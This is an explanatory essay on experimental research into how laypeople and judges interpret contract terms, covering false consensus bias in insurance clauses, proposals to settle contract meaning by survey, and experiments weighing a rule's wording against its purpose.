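# Experimental evidence on how ordinary people understand contracts and consent

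## How contract law reads agreements, and how researchers study ordinary people's views

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Most people who make contracts are laypeople, with no legal training. Over about the past two decades, legal scholars and psychologists have run surveys and experiments on how laypeople read contract terms, what they think makes a deal binding, and whether they feel bound by clauses they never read. Most of the respondents were Americans judging short written stories, and the legal background is also mostly American.

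Mobile phone plans are an ordinary source of such disputes. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against AT&T over data plans that the company had sold as "unlimited". According to the agency, AT&T had since 2011 slowed customers' connections once they used as little as 2 gigabytes in a billing period, making web browsing and video streaming difficult or nearly impossible. The agency counted more than 3.5 million affected customers. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million, under an order that forbids it to call data unlimited without prominently disclosing any material restriction on speed or amount.

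That was a case about misleading advertising. Suppose instead that one customer of such a company has a contract dispute. She signed a form without reading page nine, where a clause allows the company to slow her connection after 2 gigabytes. One question is whether "unlimited data" promises only an amount of data or also a speed. Another is whether she agreed to the clause by signing the form. A third is whether she thinks she is bound by it. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, she might have a good legal claim and never raise it because she assumes her signature ended the matter.

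### Whose meaning counts

Under the objective theory, an agreement means what a reasonable person would take the parties' words and conduct to mean, while under the subjective theory it means what the parties had in mind. American law mixes the two. Lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a 1981 summary of contract doctrine that courts often cite. Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a chapter of law-school teaching materials, reprints the relevant sections. The Restatement follows the objective theory on contract formation, so the intention a party showed counts, whatever he privately meant. But if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. For example, if a buyer and a seller of horsemeat scraps both know that their trade treats 49.5% protein as 50%, then "minimum 50% protein" in their contract allows 49.5%.

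Interpretation is harder when the parties meant different things. Under the Restatement, one party's meaning prevails if the other party had reason to know of it and the first had no reason to know of the other's. Otherwise, neither meaning binds anyone, and there may be no contract. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) retells the standard illustration, an English case from 1864. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships with that name were sailing that year, one in October and one in December, and the price of cotton fell between their arrivals. The buyer refused the cotton from the later ship, and the court sided with him because he and the seller had never had the same transaction in mind.

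Courts can't resolve every disagreement by finding that there was no contract. As Solan and colleagues point out, that finding always helps the party who owes something. If courts resolved every dispute over an insurance policy by finding that there was no insurance, insurers would profit from unclear policies.

In the phone dispute, the company may have meant "unlimited" to describe only the amount of data. If it had reason to know that customers would understand the word as a promise about speed, and the customer had no reason to suspect the narrower meaning, the customer's meaning should prevail. The company's obvious reply is that she had reason to know the narrower meaning because she could have read page nine.

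### When the wording is unclear

Courts say they aim to carry out the parties' intent, and they look for that intent mainly in the contract's words. If a term has only one reasonable reading, courts generally assume the parties meant what people ordinarily mean by it. If it has more than one, the term is ambiguous. A judge decides whether a term is ambiguous, and the parties' disagreement isn't enough to show that it is, because then any litigant could create ambiguity by disagreeing. According to Solan and colleagues, judges typically rely on their own sense of the language as native speakers, and a judge can't tell by introspection whether other speakers share it. A survey could in principle help a court find out.

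That finding affects what other evidence the court will consider. Extrinsic evidence is evidence of meaning from outside the written document, such as what the parties said while negotiating. The parol evidence rule excludes much of it. Once the parties have put their final terms in writing, earlier or simultaneous statements may not contradict those terms, though they may help explain unclear ones. Courts differ on how to apply this rule. A companion chapter in Open Casebook gives the example of a shop lease that sets the rent at 20% of the tenant's "annual profits", where the parties dispute whether that means gross or net. A strict judge looks only at the lease and, if "profits" has a settled meaning there, does not hear testimony about what the landlord and tenant told each other. A more permissive judge hears the testimony first, without the jury, and then decides whether it helps explain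 the lease. Many American courts, notably in New York, still take the strict approach.

This reflects a wider split between textualists and contextualists. Textualists give a document's wording priority over evidence of intent, purpose or context, while contextualists favor a broad inquiry into what the parties wanted. In *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, Bayern (2016), a critic of stronger forms of textualism, describes contextualists as more concerned with subjective intent and willing to admit more evidence, and textualists as defining intent objectively and preferring less evidence.

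A term's purpose is the goal it serves, which is different from what someone intended the words to mean. The Restatement gives the example of a divorced father who agrees to pay $1,200 a year for his son's benefit until the son enters college, and more while he is in college. The son finishes high school at 19 and goes into the army. Read literally, the agreement requires the father to pay the yearly sum, but if its main purpose was to pay for the son's maintenance and education, the father owes nothing during the military service.

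When a contract term still has two reasonable readings, another rule favors the one that is worse for the side that wrote it. Section 206 of the Restatement, reprinted by the online law collection Trans-Lex, prefers the meaning that "operates against the party who supplies the words". The rationale is that drafters look after their own interests, are better placed to notice an uncertainty, and may even have left a term obscure on purpose. The rule therefore matters most for standard-form contracts, which one side drafts for many customers who can only accept or reject them.

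The rule that unclear terms are read against the party who drafted them matters less when the parties have similar bargaining power. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case, a landowner and a developer disagreed about whether their lease required buildings on every lot by a certain date, or only lots ready for building. The trial judge found that each had meant something different and awarded the landowner $93,695.75 because the developer had drafted the clause. The appeals court reversed the award. Both sides knew the real estate business and had negotiated this provision, and nothing in the record showed that the developer had chosen the words.

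### Terms that nobody reads

The phone company's page-nine argument rests on the duty to read, which Benoliel and Becher's *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) describes as a burden on each party to read a contract before agreeing to it. In practice, a person who signs is generally bound by terms they had the chance to read, even if they didn't read them. Consumers don't read standard-form contracts, and Benoliel and Becher add that prominent law professors and the Chief Justice of the United States don't either. Courts still routinely apply the duty to consumer contracts, including online ones.

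Courts knowingly enforce terms that consumers haven't read. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held customers of Everly Well, a seller of home health tests, to online terms they had accepted by ticking a box. The court acknowledged that reasonable consumers won't read such terms, as the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Consumers Who Don't Read "Clickwraps" Are Still Bound By Them*. Goldman calls this mismatch between the law and reasonable behavior a "crisis of online contracts". According to Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, scholars have objected for more than a century that consent to unread terms isn't real consent. Barnes disputes that consensus, and the courts have not adopted it.

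The parol evidence rule has limits that matter to buyers whom a salesperson has misled. In another Open Casebook example, a shopper asks for an icemaker that makes new ice every 30 minutes. The clerk recommends a model as ideal, and the shopper signs a form stating that the manufacturer gives no warranties and that sales staff cannot change this. The machine takes four hours to make new ice. Many courts would now let the shopper testify about what the clerk said, reasoning that the conversation is better evidence of the deal on that point than fine print that customers rarely read. The rest of the form would still bind the shopper. If the clerk made a false statement of fact, the shopper could also claim misrepresentation, which the parol evidence rule never prevents a buyer from proving.

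### How researchers test what people think

Much of this doctrine refers to ordinary people, through "ordinary meaning" or what a reasonable person would understand. Legal theorists have long interpreted these standards by consulting their own intuitions about imagined cases. In experimental jurisprudence, researchers present such cases to larger groups of people. Tobia, in *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2022), defines the field as scholarship that addresses questions of legal theory with empirical data, typically from experiments. The term has had this sense since around 2014, and the field now covers causation, intent, punishment and consent as well as contract.

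Researchers study ordinary people's views of contracts mainly through vignette experiments. Participants read a short story (the vignette) and answer a question about it. The researchers write two or more versions that differ in one detail and randomly assign each participant to one.

For the phone plan, researchers might randomly assign half of 400 participants to read that the slowdown clause was on page one of the form, and half to read that it was on page nine. Everyone is then asked whether the customer agreed to the slowdown. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, schooling and grievances against phone companies, so a clear difference in their answers suggests that the page number caused it. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 45% of the second say yes (invented numbers). With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a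 measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 5 percentage points. If the page number made no difference, a gap of 15 points or more would occur in roughly one in 400 such experiments.

Participants may have no idea that the page number swayed them, and that is a real advantage over asking people what matters to them. It also leaves open whether they would stand by the influence once they noticed it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń that took this up. A strawberry farmer decides not to install flood barriers. In one version the river stays low; in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read only the second version rated the flood as considerably more likely, objectively, than those who read only the first. When other participants saw both versions side by side, the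 difference disappeared. Kneer and Skoczeń concluded that people don't really think the outcome bears on the earlier probability, and that the first result was a mistake in applying their own concept. (The side-by-side format has a drawback of its own, which is that participants can see exactly what the researchers changed.)

Most studies use laypeople, though some recruit law students, lawyers or judges. Researchers can test directly whether legal training changes people's answers by giving both groups the same vignettes. They usually find lay participants through online panels, which are companies that pay people small sums to answer surveys.

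The quality of these panels varies. Data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, long a popular source, had deteriorated badly by around 2020. More recently, researchers have worried about chatbots filling in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The panel company Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Many of the contract experiments are older than public chatbots, so the likelier problem in those is people who answered carelessly.

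Nobody has yet estimated how many findings in experimental jurisprudence hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. The nearest evidence comes from experimental philosophy, which uses similar methods. A team that repeated 40 studies in that field got the original result about 70% of the time. That rate is higher than the one a well-known replication project found in psychology, but a single contract study that nobody has repeated is still weak evidence for a firm conclusion. American results also may not hold in other countries, where contract law and business habits differ.

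### From answers to conduct, and to law

A vignette experiment can show what people believe about a case and which details change that belief. The evidence is mixed on how well such experiments predict what people would do with their own money at stake.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tested whether employers' survey answers matched their actual hiring decisions. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants the employers invited to interview. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. The applicants varied in ethnic background, which employers might be reluctant to admit they consider, and in whether they had dropped out of higher education, which is a less sensitive criterion.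 The survey answers matched the real invitations poorly on both, even when the researchers excluded respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort.

Survey answers matched real behavior much more closely in an earlier test. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with Swiss votes on immigrants' applications for citizenship. In the most accurate format, where respondents judged two applicants side by side, the estimated effects were within about 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

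The implications of the German result for contract research depend on what participants had to answer. Social scientists first developed vignettes to measure attitudes and judgments, and answering "Is this customer bound by the clause?" requires a judgment. Answering "Would you complain to the company?" requires participants to predict their own behavior. The German result is a reason to trust those predictions less, since a person who says she would fight a charge may just pay it when she is actually charged.

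Experiments cannot settle what the law should be. If most people thought that a clause on page nine bound the customer, a court would still need a reason to agree with them, and a legislature might treat the same finding as a reason to ban such clauses. Many researchers accept this, and some conclude that the law should reject the lay view they documented.

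## How far people agree on what a contract term covers

In contract disputes, both parties often know what a word ordinarily means but disagree about whether it fits something unusual that has happened. For example, a phone company that cut its customers off at 2 gigabytes would plainly not be selling unlimited data, but it is harder to say whether a company that slows them down at that point is selling it.

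### Why agreement fades at the edges of a category

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich, though nobody doubts that an ostrich is a bird. People also start to disagree about what belongs in a category as the examples become less typical. Everyone agrees that a table is furniture, but some people would call a lamp a poor example of furniture, and others would say it isn't furniture at all.

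Solan and colleagues illustrate this with a 1981 study of the word "lie" by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. In a typical lie, the speaker says something false, knows it is false, and means to deceive. Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories that combined these elements in different ways. They asked 67 people to rate the statement in each story from 1 (sure it wasn't a lie) to 7 (sure it was).

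One story had all three elements. Moe has eaten a cake that Juliet was saving for guests, and when she asks him about it, he denies it. The average rating was 6.96, and all 67 people called it a lie. In another story, a man phones in sick on the day of a championship game, and his slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning. He meant to deceive his boss but told the truth. That story averaged 4.61, near the midpoint of 4. In a third, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex that week. She replies that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with the ex the night before. That story averaged 3.48.

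The averages near the midpoint mostly reflected disagreement rather than uncertainty. In the stomach ache story, 57% thought the man had lied, 31% thought he hadn't, and 12% couldn't decide. In Mary's case, 27% saw a lie, 63% didn't, and 10% couldn't decide. People apparently disagree about whether a statement must be false to be a lie. A typical lie doesn't reveal this disagreement because it has every element that people might require.

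The psychologist James Hampton and colleagues found a similar split with a story about a hummingbird that slowly turns into something that looks and acts like a bee. Of their participants, 38% classified the animal by its appearance, and 28% said it was a hummingbird throughout. Another 16% decided based on whether toxins or natural development had caused the change.

Drafters write contracts with typical events in mind, so most events are easy to classify. Nobody disputes that a mudslide is "earth movement", a common exclusion in property insurance. In less typical cases, courts disagree much as Coleman and Kay's participants did. Many policies also exclude harm caused by "pollution". In 2007 a federal court in Kansas heard a dispute about cattle feed that arrived with metal fragments in it, allegedly because the trucking company hadn't cleaned its trucks after carrying scrap. The trucking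 company's policy defined pollution as any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant, and the court held that this unambiguously included the metal. The Supreme Court of Illinois had earlier limited such a clause to the hazards that people traditionally associate with environmental pollution.

Courts also disagree about whether conflicting rulings make a clause ambiguous. An Ohio court held in 1934 that an insurance clause is ambiguous when courts elsewhere have read it in conflicting ways. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected that approach in another Ohio dispute, reasoning that it had to apply clear language as written, however other courts had read it.

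### What laypeople and judges made of "pollution"

The 1992 court's approach works only if judges can tell when language is clear. False consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own judgment, makes that difficult. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House, students who preferred brown bread guessed that 52% of students shared their taste, while students who preferred white bread guessed that only 37.4% preferred brown. Some gap is reasonable, since a person's own taste is slight evidence about other people's. But a 1993 study found that telling people about the bias in advance made no statistically significant difference to their estimates.

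Solan and colleagues looked for the same bias in readers of insurance policies. They approached 120 people waiting at a concession stand in a park and offered a $2 donation to charity for taking part. Each person read one story. In the pollution story, workers at a company that sells sand for sandblasting take off their masks after a test, breathe in sand containing bacteria, and fall ill. One worker sues the company and wins, and the company claims on its insurance. In the earth movement story, a ski lodge uses dynamite to level ground, and the underground shock damages a house a quarter of a mile away. The homeowners sue and win, and the lodge claims on its insurance.

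Both stories came in two versions. In the exclusion version, the policy excluded harm from pollution or earth movement, so a finding that the term applied favored the insurer. In the coverage version, the policyholder had bought extra protection against that harm, so the same finding meant the insurer had to pay. Participants said whether pollution (or earth movement) had caused the damage, then estimated how many out of 100 volunteers would agree with them.

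The researchers also gave the exclusion versions to 64 state and federal judges at a conference. The judges estimated how many other judges and how many laypeople would agree with them.

| Story | Answer | Laypeople giving it | Their estimate of agreement among laypeople | Judges giving it | Their estimate of agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% | 12.1% | 69.5% |
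| Pollution | No | 41.7% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Pollution | Can't decide | 13.3% | 38.4% | 27.3% | 77.2% |
| Earth movement | Yes | 40% | 67.4% | 22.6% | 71% |
| Earth movement | No | 40% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Earth movement | Can't decide | 20% | 36.5% | 6.5% | 79% |

The researchers gave each person an error score, the share of people she thought agreed with her minus the share who really did. Suppose a layperson says that pollution caused the illness and guesses that 70% of people would agree. In fact 45% did, so her error is 70 − 45 = 25 points. Someone who answered no, as 41.7% did, and guessed 35% would score 35 − 41.7 = −6.7 points, a slight underestimate.

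The 60 laypeople who read the pollution story overestimated how many others agreed with them by an average of 19.4 points. The average overestimate was 15.5 points for the 27 who said yes, 21.7 for the 25 who said no, and 25.1 for the 8 who were undecided. For the earth movement story, the overall average was 23.5 points. In both stories, neither yes nor no had a majority among laypeople, yet people on each side believed, on average, that at least 60% of others agreed with them. Of the 60 who read the pollution story, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer.

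Inattention probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In a pilot study of clear cases, such as toxic sludge from a uranium mill seeping into a town's drinking water, 92% of the answers were correct.

Judges agreed with one another more than laypeople did. Their estimates of how many other judges shared their view were off by an average of 25.9 points for pollution and 15.0 for earth movement, but the errors differed greatly between majority and minority. The 22 judges who thought the blast was not earth movement expected 72.5% of judges to agree, and 71% did. The seven who thought it was earth movement expected almost the same level of agreement and were wrong by 48 points. These figures may mean that judges expect about 70% agreement whatever they answer, which is about right only for those in the majority.

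In the pollution story, more than half of the judges' total error came from the nine who couldn't decide. (The article's discussion gives the share of undecided judges as 13.3%, but that is the figure for laypeople.) Solan and colleagues consider this error harmless if an undecided judge then treats the language as ambiguous. They worry about the judge who is confident in a reading that only a small minority shares, because she may think the words are plain and refuse to hear extrinsic evidence.

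The judges also overestimated how many laypeople agreed with them, by about 17 percentage points for pollution and 22 for earth movement. Their strong leaning towards "no" could reflect their legal training or how they understood the words, and the study can't separate the two. They saw only the exclusion version, in which "no" made the insurer pay, and judges know the rule that courts read unclear policies against the company that wrote them.

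Laypeople showed no sign of favoring or disfavoring insurers. In the pollution story, 13 of 30 said yes when that meant the insurer didn't have to pay, and 14 of 30 said yes when it meant the insurer did. For earth movement, the numbers were 13 and 11. But with groups this small, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among courts, or among the members of an appeals panel, as evidence that a term is ambiguous, and as better evidence than any one judge's confidence. They would also put more of the burden on insurers, who know from past litigation which events cause disputes and could name them in the policy. Before somebody falls ill, a policyholder is unlikely to wonder whether bacteria in sand count as pollution.

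### A larger test with more terms

Two terms and 184 people are a narrow base for conclusions about contract language in general. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, tested 25 terms from home and vehicle insurance with 1,380 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They wrote 46 groups of three scenarios, with the same policy but a different event in each scenario of a group. The researchers thought one event clearly fell within the policy, one clearly fell outside it, and one was open to dispute.

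For example, Tom's home insurance covers "wind damage", which the policy defines as damage from winds of at least 55 mph. In the clear case, a wind of that speed damages his roof. In the case meant to fall outside the policy, Tom is working on the roof in a strong wind when his phone startles him and he drops a toolbox. In the disputed case, the wind drives waves from a nearby lake into the house. Participants judged one case of each kind, each about a different term, and estimated how many out of 100 people would agree with them.

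In the disputed scenarios, people overestimated agreement with their own answer by an average of 15.3 points (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 16.5). That is somewhat less than in the earlier study, but it shows that the bias extends beyond "pollution" and "earth movement". The bias also persisted when terms were defined. The researchers adapted their definitions from an insurer's customer materials, and people still disagreed about what the words in them meant. In Tom's case, the definition leaves unclear whether damage caused by wind-driven waves is damage "from" wind.

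The bias varied widely between scenarios. When actual agreement with an answer was 10 points higher, people's estimates were only about 2 points higher. People in a small minority therefore overestimated agreement the most, and where nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes underestimated it slightly. This fits the earlier findings about judges, but Waldon and colleagues tested no judges, so their study does not directly support those findings.

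The two studies disagree on whether readers favor the policyholder. When Waldon and colleagues thought a claim was clearly covered, 89% of answers agreed. When they thought it clearly wasn't, only 72% did, and many of the other participants said the insurer should pay. Participants may have wanted policyholders to win. Another explanation, which the researchers offer, is that they misjudged their own scenarios and showed some false consensus bias themselves. In two groups of scenarios about identity theft, for instance, similar shares of people granted coverage in all three scenarios. Both of those policies stated what the insurance excluded, and people find negative wording harder to process.

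A third possibility is that some people lean towards "yes" whatever the question. "Yes" always meant coverage in this study, whereas Solan and colleagues varied its meaning. Participants still agreed almost completely on some claims. When lightning cut the power and a man set fire to his roof by dropping a candle, only 3% thought that his "storm damage" insurance should pay.

### Settling a dispute by survey

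If a judge's sense of how other people read a clause can't be trusted, a court could survey people instead. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) propose that courts do this routinely. Under their four-step survey interpretation method, a court would put the disputed language to a large sample of people and adopt the majority's reading. American courts have accepted surveys for decades in trademark and advertising cases, for example to show whether shoppers confuse two brands.

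1. Recruit people like those who sign this kind of contract. A consumer contract calls for a national sample of consumers, and a contract between diamond dealers might call for other diamond dealers. None of them should have a stake in the case.
2. Show them the disputed clause, describe what happened, and ask whether the clause applies. Some respondents, chosen at random, can read a different wording, which reveals whether a clearer clause would have changed the answer.
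3. Adopt the reading that a clear majority supports.
4. If no reading clearly wins, treat the term as ambiguous. In a standard-form contract, the rule against the drafter can then decide the case for the customer.

In *How To Interpret A Contract?*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2018) apply this to several real disputes. In one, Rebecca Moore's neighbors paid her to look after their son at her home. The boy was hurt while she was making a meal for him and her own child, and his parents sued her. Moore's homeowner's policy with State Farm excluded injuries arising from "business pursuits", except those from activities "ordinarily incident to nonbusiness pursuits". An Illinois trial court ruled for State Farm, and the appeals court reversed.

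Among survey respondents who read this clause, 47% thought that the policy did not cover the injury and 34% thought that it did. The insurer's reading fell short of a majority, so the insurer arguably deserved to lose under the survey method. A second group read a shorter clause that excluded injuries from the homeowner's business pursuits and made no exception. In that group, 58% sided with the insurer and 28% with Moore. Ben-Shahar and colleagues conclude that State Farm might have won if it had tested its wording in advance and adopted the simpler text. However, the shorter clause also changes the deal, because it drops the exception that was the best argument for covering someone who was making lunch for two children.

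The second case, *Vargas v. Insurance Company of North America*, arose after a plane flying from New York to Puerto Rico crashed in international waters. The insurance policy covered only accidents "within" the United States and its territories, Canada or Mexico. The trial court ruled for the insurer, and the appeals court reversed. Of 1,000 survey respondents, 51% thought the policy definitely or probably did not cover the crash, and 26% thought it definitely or probably did. The researchers regard this as a clear win for the insurer and think the survey might have changed the appeals court's mind.

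Both outcomes depend on whether the court counts respondents who took neither side. If it leaves them out, the insurer's share rises from 47% to 58% in Moore's case and from 51% to 66% in the plane case, giving it a majority in both. If it includes them, the insurer's 51% in the plane case is within sampling error of half, given 1,000 respondents, although its lead over the opposite reading is far too large to be due to chance.

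The majority rule also fits poorly with the legal test for ambiguity, under which a term is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. About a quarter of respondents thought the policy covered the plane crash. If their reading is reasonable, the clause is ambiguous even though most people disagree with them, and a court that fully accepted the survey's results could still apply the rule against the drafter and decide for the policyholder. Solan and colleagues likewise advise treating disagreement as evidence of ambiguity.

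### Cost, context and unread words

A survey may cost more than a consumer dispute is worth. Waldon and colleagues paid their 1,380 respondents 85 cents each, or about $1,170 in total. The experts who design the survey and the other side's experts who attack it are likely to cost more. In a $54 million dispute involving Black & Decker over product appearance, a court ordered a new trial because the survey evidence was deeply flawed.

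The proponents expect savings overall. David Hoffman, a law professor who reviewed the proposal for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says they hope for less litigation, shorter and more readable contracts, and an end to companies wearing opponents down with expensive lawyers. A survey about a standard form could also help settle disputes with many other customers who signed it. Language models may be an even cheaper substitute. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) found that the models could predict a hidden term from the rest of a contract more often than laypeople, who did so about half the time.

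Survey respondents usually read one clause and a short account of the facts, while the real customer may have had a whole policy and a conversation with a sales agent. Hoffman notes that the proposal leaves open how much context to provide. Adding more makes the survey more realistic but gives the parties more to dispute, because each will want respondents to see the details that help its case.

Respondents who see only a snippet of a contract may fill in the rest from what they already believe. Ben-Shahar and colleagues describe an experiment about Gmail and Yahoo, which both scanned users' emails to show them personalized advertisements. The same judge had ruled that Yahoo's policy notified users of this and Gmail's did not. Respondents read a passage adapted from one of the two policies, and by wide margins both groups thought it allowed the scanning. The researchers conclude that the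 two policies were equally clear. But the Yahoo passage mentioned tailored advertising, while the Gmail passage covered only screening, filtering and removing content. Respondents may have known how free email services make money, in which case the survey measured their expectations about email companies more than their understanding of the text.

Hoffman has a more basic doubt about using surveys to interpret consumer contracts. Nobody expects customers to read most of the terms, so he finds it somewhat perverse to let attentive, motivated respondents decide what they mean. The proponents' answer, which he quotes in Jotwell, is "it's the law!" They argue that courts already ask how an ordinary recipient would understand a contractual message, and that a survey is a better guide to this than a judge's guess. Hoffman accepts this as a statement of doctrine but regards the search for objective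 meaning as a legal fiction. The reply is a sound defense of surveys over judges, because a judge also reads closely what the customer never read. But it doesn't show that either reading matches what the customer expected when she signed.

In Adams Drafting's *Should Contract Provisions Mean What Most People Think They Mean?*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argues against a related proposal that courts give clauses the meaning most lawyers think they have. He asks why a survey should leave out clients and the staff who monitor a deal after signing, whether a plurality is enough to settle the meaning, and what a court should do when the answers don't fall into distinct categories. He also thinks the majority is often wrong. He reports that lawyers copy "indemnify and hold harmless" from old contracts, and that when he asks why they need both phrases, they tell him someone once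 said they did.

That last objection is stronger against surveys of lawyers than against surveys of consumers. A lawyer can be mistaken about whether a stock phrase is useful. But when a company sells insurance to the public, the court is trying to establish something close to what most buyers think the policy's words mean.

### Dictionaries and collections of text

Judges who distrust their own intuitions already turn to dictionaries, but dictionaries leave them free to pick the definition they like. Some judges now search a corpus, a large collection of texts that shows how people use a word. The advantage of a corpus over a survey is that nobody wrote the texts with the lawsuit in mind, but most of the texts are about other things. A search for "pollution" will find many texts about rivers and smokestacks and perhaps none about bacteria in sandblasting sand.

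In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia tested how well dictionaries and data on word usage match people's own understanding of a word. Some participants relied on their own understanding to judge whether things belonged to a category, such as whether an airplane is a vehicle. Others judged the same things using a dictionary definition or usage data. Neither tool reliably matched the first group's judgments. Dictionary definitions tended to produce broad readings, while usage data tended to produce narrow, typical ones. Tobia also warns that a use missing from the data may still fall within a word's ordinary meaning, since people can accept unusual examples that they rarely have reason to write about.

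These results favor surveys for learning how people would apply a word to a particular event. But survey answers, unlike the text in a corpus, can depend on how the researcher asks the question.

### Preferences and the wording of the question

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, surveyed more than 1,500 law students about ambiguous federal statutes. The students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy and, setting that preference aside, which side had the better reading of the statute. The wording of the second question varied between students.

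In one case, a man charged with selling pornographic videotapes that showed a minor said he hadn't known her age. The statute punished people who "knowingly" shipped such material, and the two sides disagreed about whether the seller had to know that the performer was a minor. When students judged which reading better fitted the ordinary meaning of the text, between 16% and 89% chose the defendant's, depending on how much they wanted him to win. When other students judged which reading "ordinary readers of English" would choose, between 57% and 63% chose the defendant's, whatever outcome they preferred. Asking about ordinary readers weakened the link between students' answers and their preferences in all four cases that the article examines in detail, though much of the link remained in some of them.

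Farnsworth and colleagues studied law students reading statutes, so the size of the effect may differ for laypeople reading contracts. The link between preference and reading is also a correlation, and some students may have favored an outcome because they thought the statute required it. Still, a small change in the question changed the answers a lot, and anyone designing a survey for a court would have to choose one wording or the other.

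Asking respondents what ordinary readers would think calls for a prediction about other people, which both laypeople and judges got wrong in the insurance studies. If respondents instead give their own reading, researchers can count the answers and nobody has to predict them. Respondents' preferences then distort the total only if they lean the same way across the sample, as they would if most people wanted policyholders to beat insurers. A survey can check for this by copying the design of Solan and colleagues and showing half of the respondents a version in which the same reading helps the other side.

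### When laypeople expect a legal meaning

In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse found that laypeople often don't read legal documents as ordinary English, contrary to another assumption behind surveys of laypeople. Across several studies, participants paid attention to the kind of text they were reading and regularly took terms in laws to have technical legal meanings.

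Their argument concerns statutes, and people may approach a phone contract differently. But if people make the same assumption about contracts, a respondent who says whether bacteria are "pollution" under an insurance policy may be guessing what the word means to lawyers. Even if most respondents made the same guess, it would be poor evidence of the legal meaning, which a court can look up.

Ben-Shahar and colleagues argue that consumer contracts are often written for laypeople, so courts should interpret them as laypeople do. This argument is weaker if laypeople expect the words to have a meaning that only lawyers know. A survey could measure how common this expectation is for a given clause by first asking respondents whether they think the disputed word has a special legal meaning.

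## How people weigh wording against purpose and intent

People who agree on what a word in a contract covers may still disagree about whether that should decide a dispute. Suppose a lease forbids dogs, and a tenant has an old dog that never barks and hardly moves. Nobody doubts that the word "dog" covers the animal, but if the landlord added the clause to prevent noise, some people will think the tenant has done nothing the clause was meant to stop.

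*Purposes in Law and in Life* (Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example from earlier legal theory that concerns intent rather than purpose. A mother who confuses "autobahn" with "ottoman" leaves a note asking her child to pull the autobahn up to the sofa, and the child understands that she means the ottoman.

Most of the experiments described here test how purpose influences people's reading of rules set by one side, such as a ban on vehicles in a park. Contract disputes usually depend on what two parties intended, so the results are indirect evidence about contracts, and some apply better than others.

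### No vehicles in the park

The park rule comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart thought that a rule's words have a core of settled meaning. People can argue about whether a rule against vehicles covers roller skates, but it plainly covers an ordinary car, and nobody needs moral reasoning to see that. Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allows the memorial. He thought readers rely on a rule's purpose even in the cases that look easiest.

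Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, turned this into an experiment. If the park rule is meant to keep visitors safe, there are four possible kinds of case. The examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of the design.

| What forbids the act | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Someone drives a car through the park at full speed |
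| Wording only | Someone mounts a working truck on a pedestal as a monument |
| Purpose only | Someone walks through the park swinging a chainsaw in all directions |
| Neither | Someone walks calmly into the park |

Hart and Fuller would agree about the speeding car and the calm walker but disagree about the truck and the chainsaw. If people follow the wording, they should see a violation more often in the truck case than in the chainsaw case. The reverse should hold if they follow the purpose.

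The researchers gave 200 volunteers four rules: no vehicles in the park, no shoes in the house, no sleeping at the station and no cellphones in class. Each volunteer judged four kinds of case, one for each rule. The estimated chance that a volunteer saw a violation was 62% when only the rule's wording forbade the act and 22% when only its purpose did. Wording clearly mattered more, but many volunteers, an estimated 38%, still excused an act that only the wording forbade.

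The other two rates can be worked out from the reported effects. Breaking the wording multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 43, and defeating the purpose multiplied them by about 7.7. The 62% rate for acts that broke only the wording equals odds of 1.63 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7.7 gives about 12.5 to 1, or 93%, for acts that broke both. Dividing them by 43 gives a rate of about 4% for acts that broke neither. So purpose could change few answers when it agreed with wording that already condemned the act, but many when the two conflicted.

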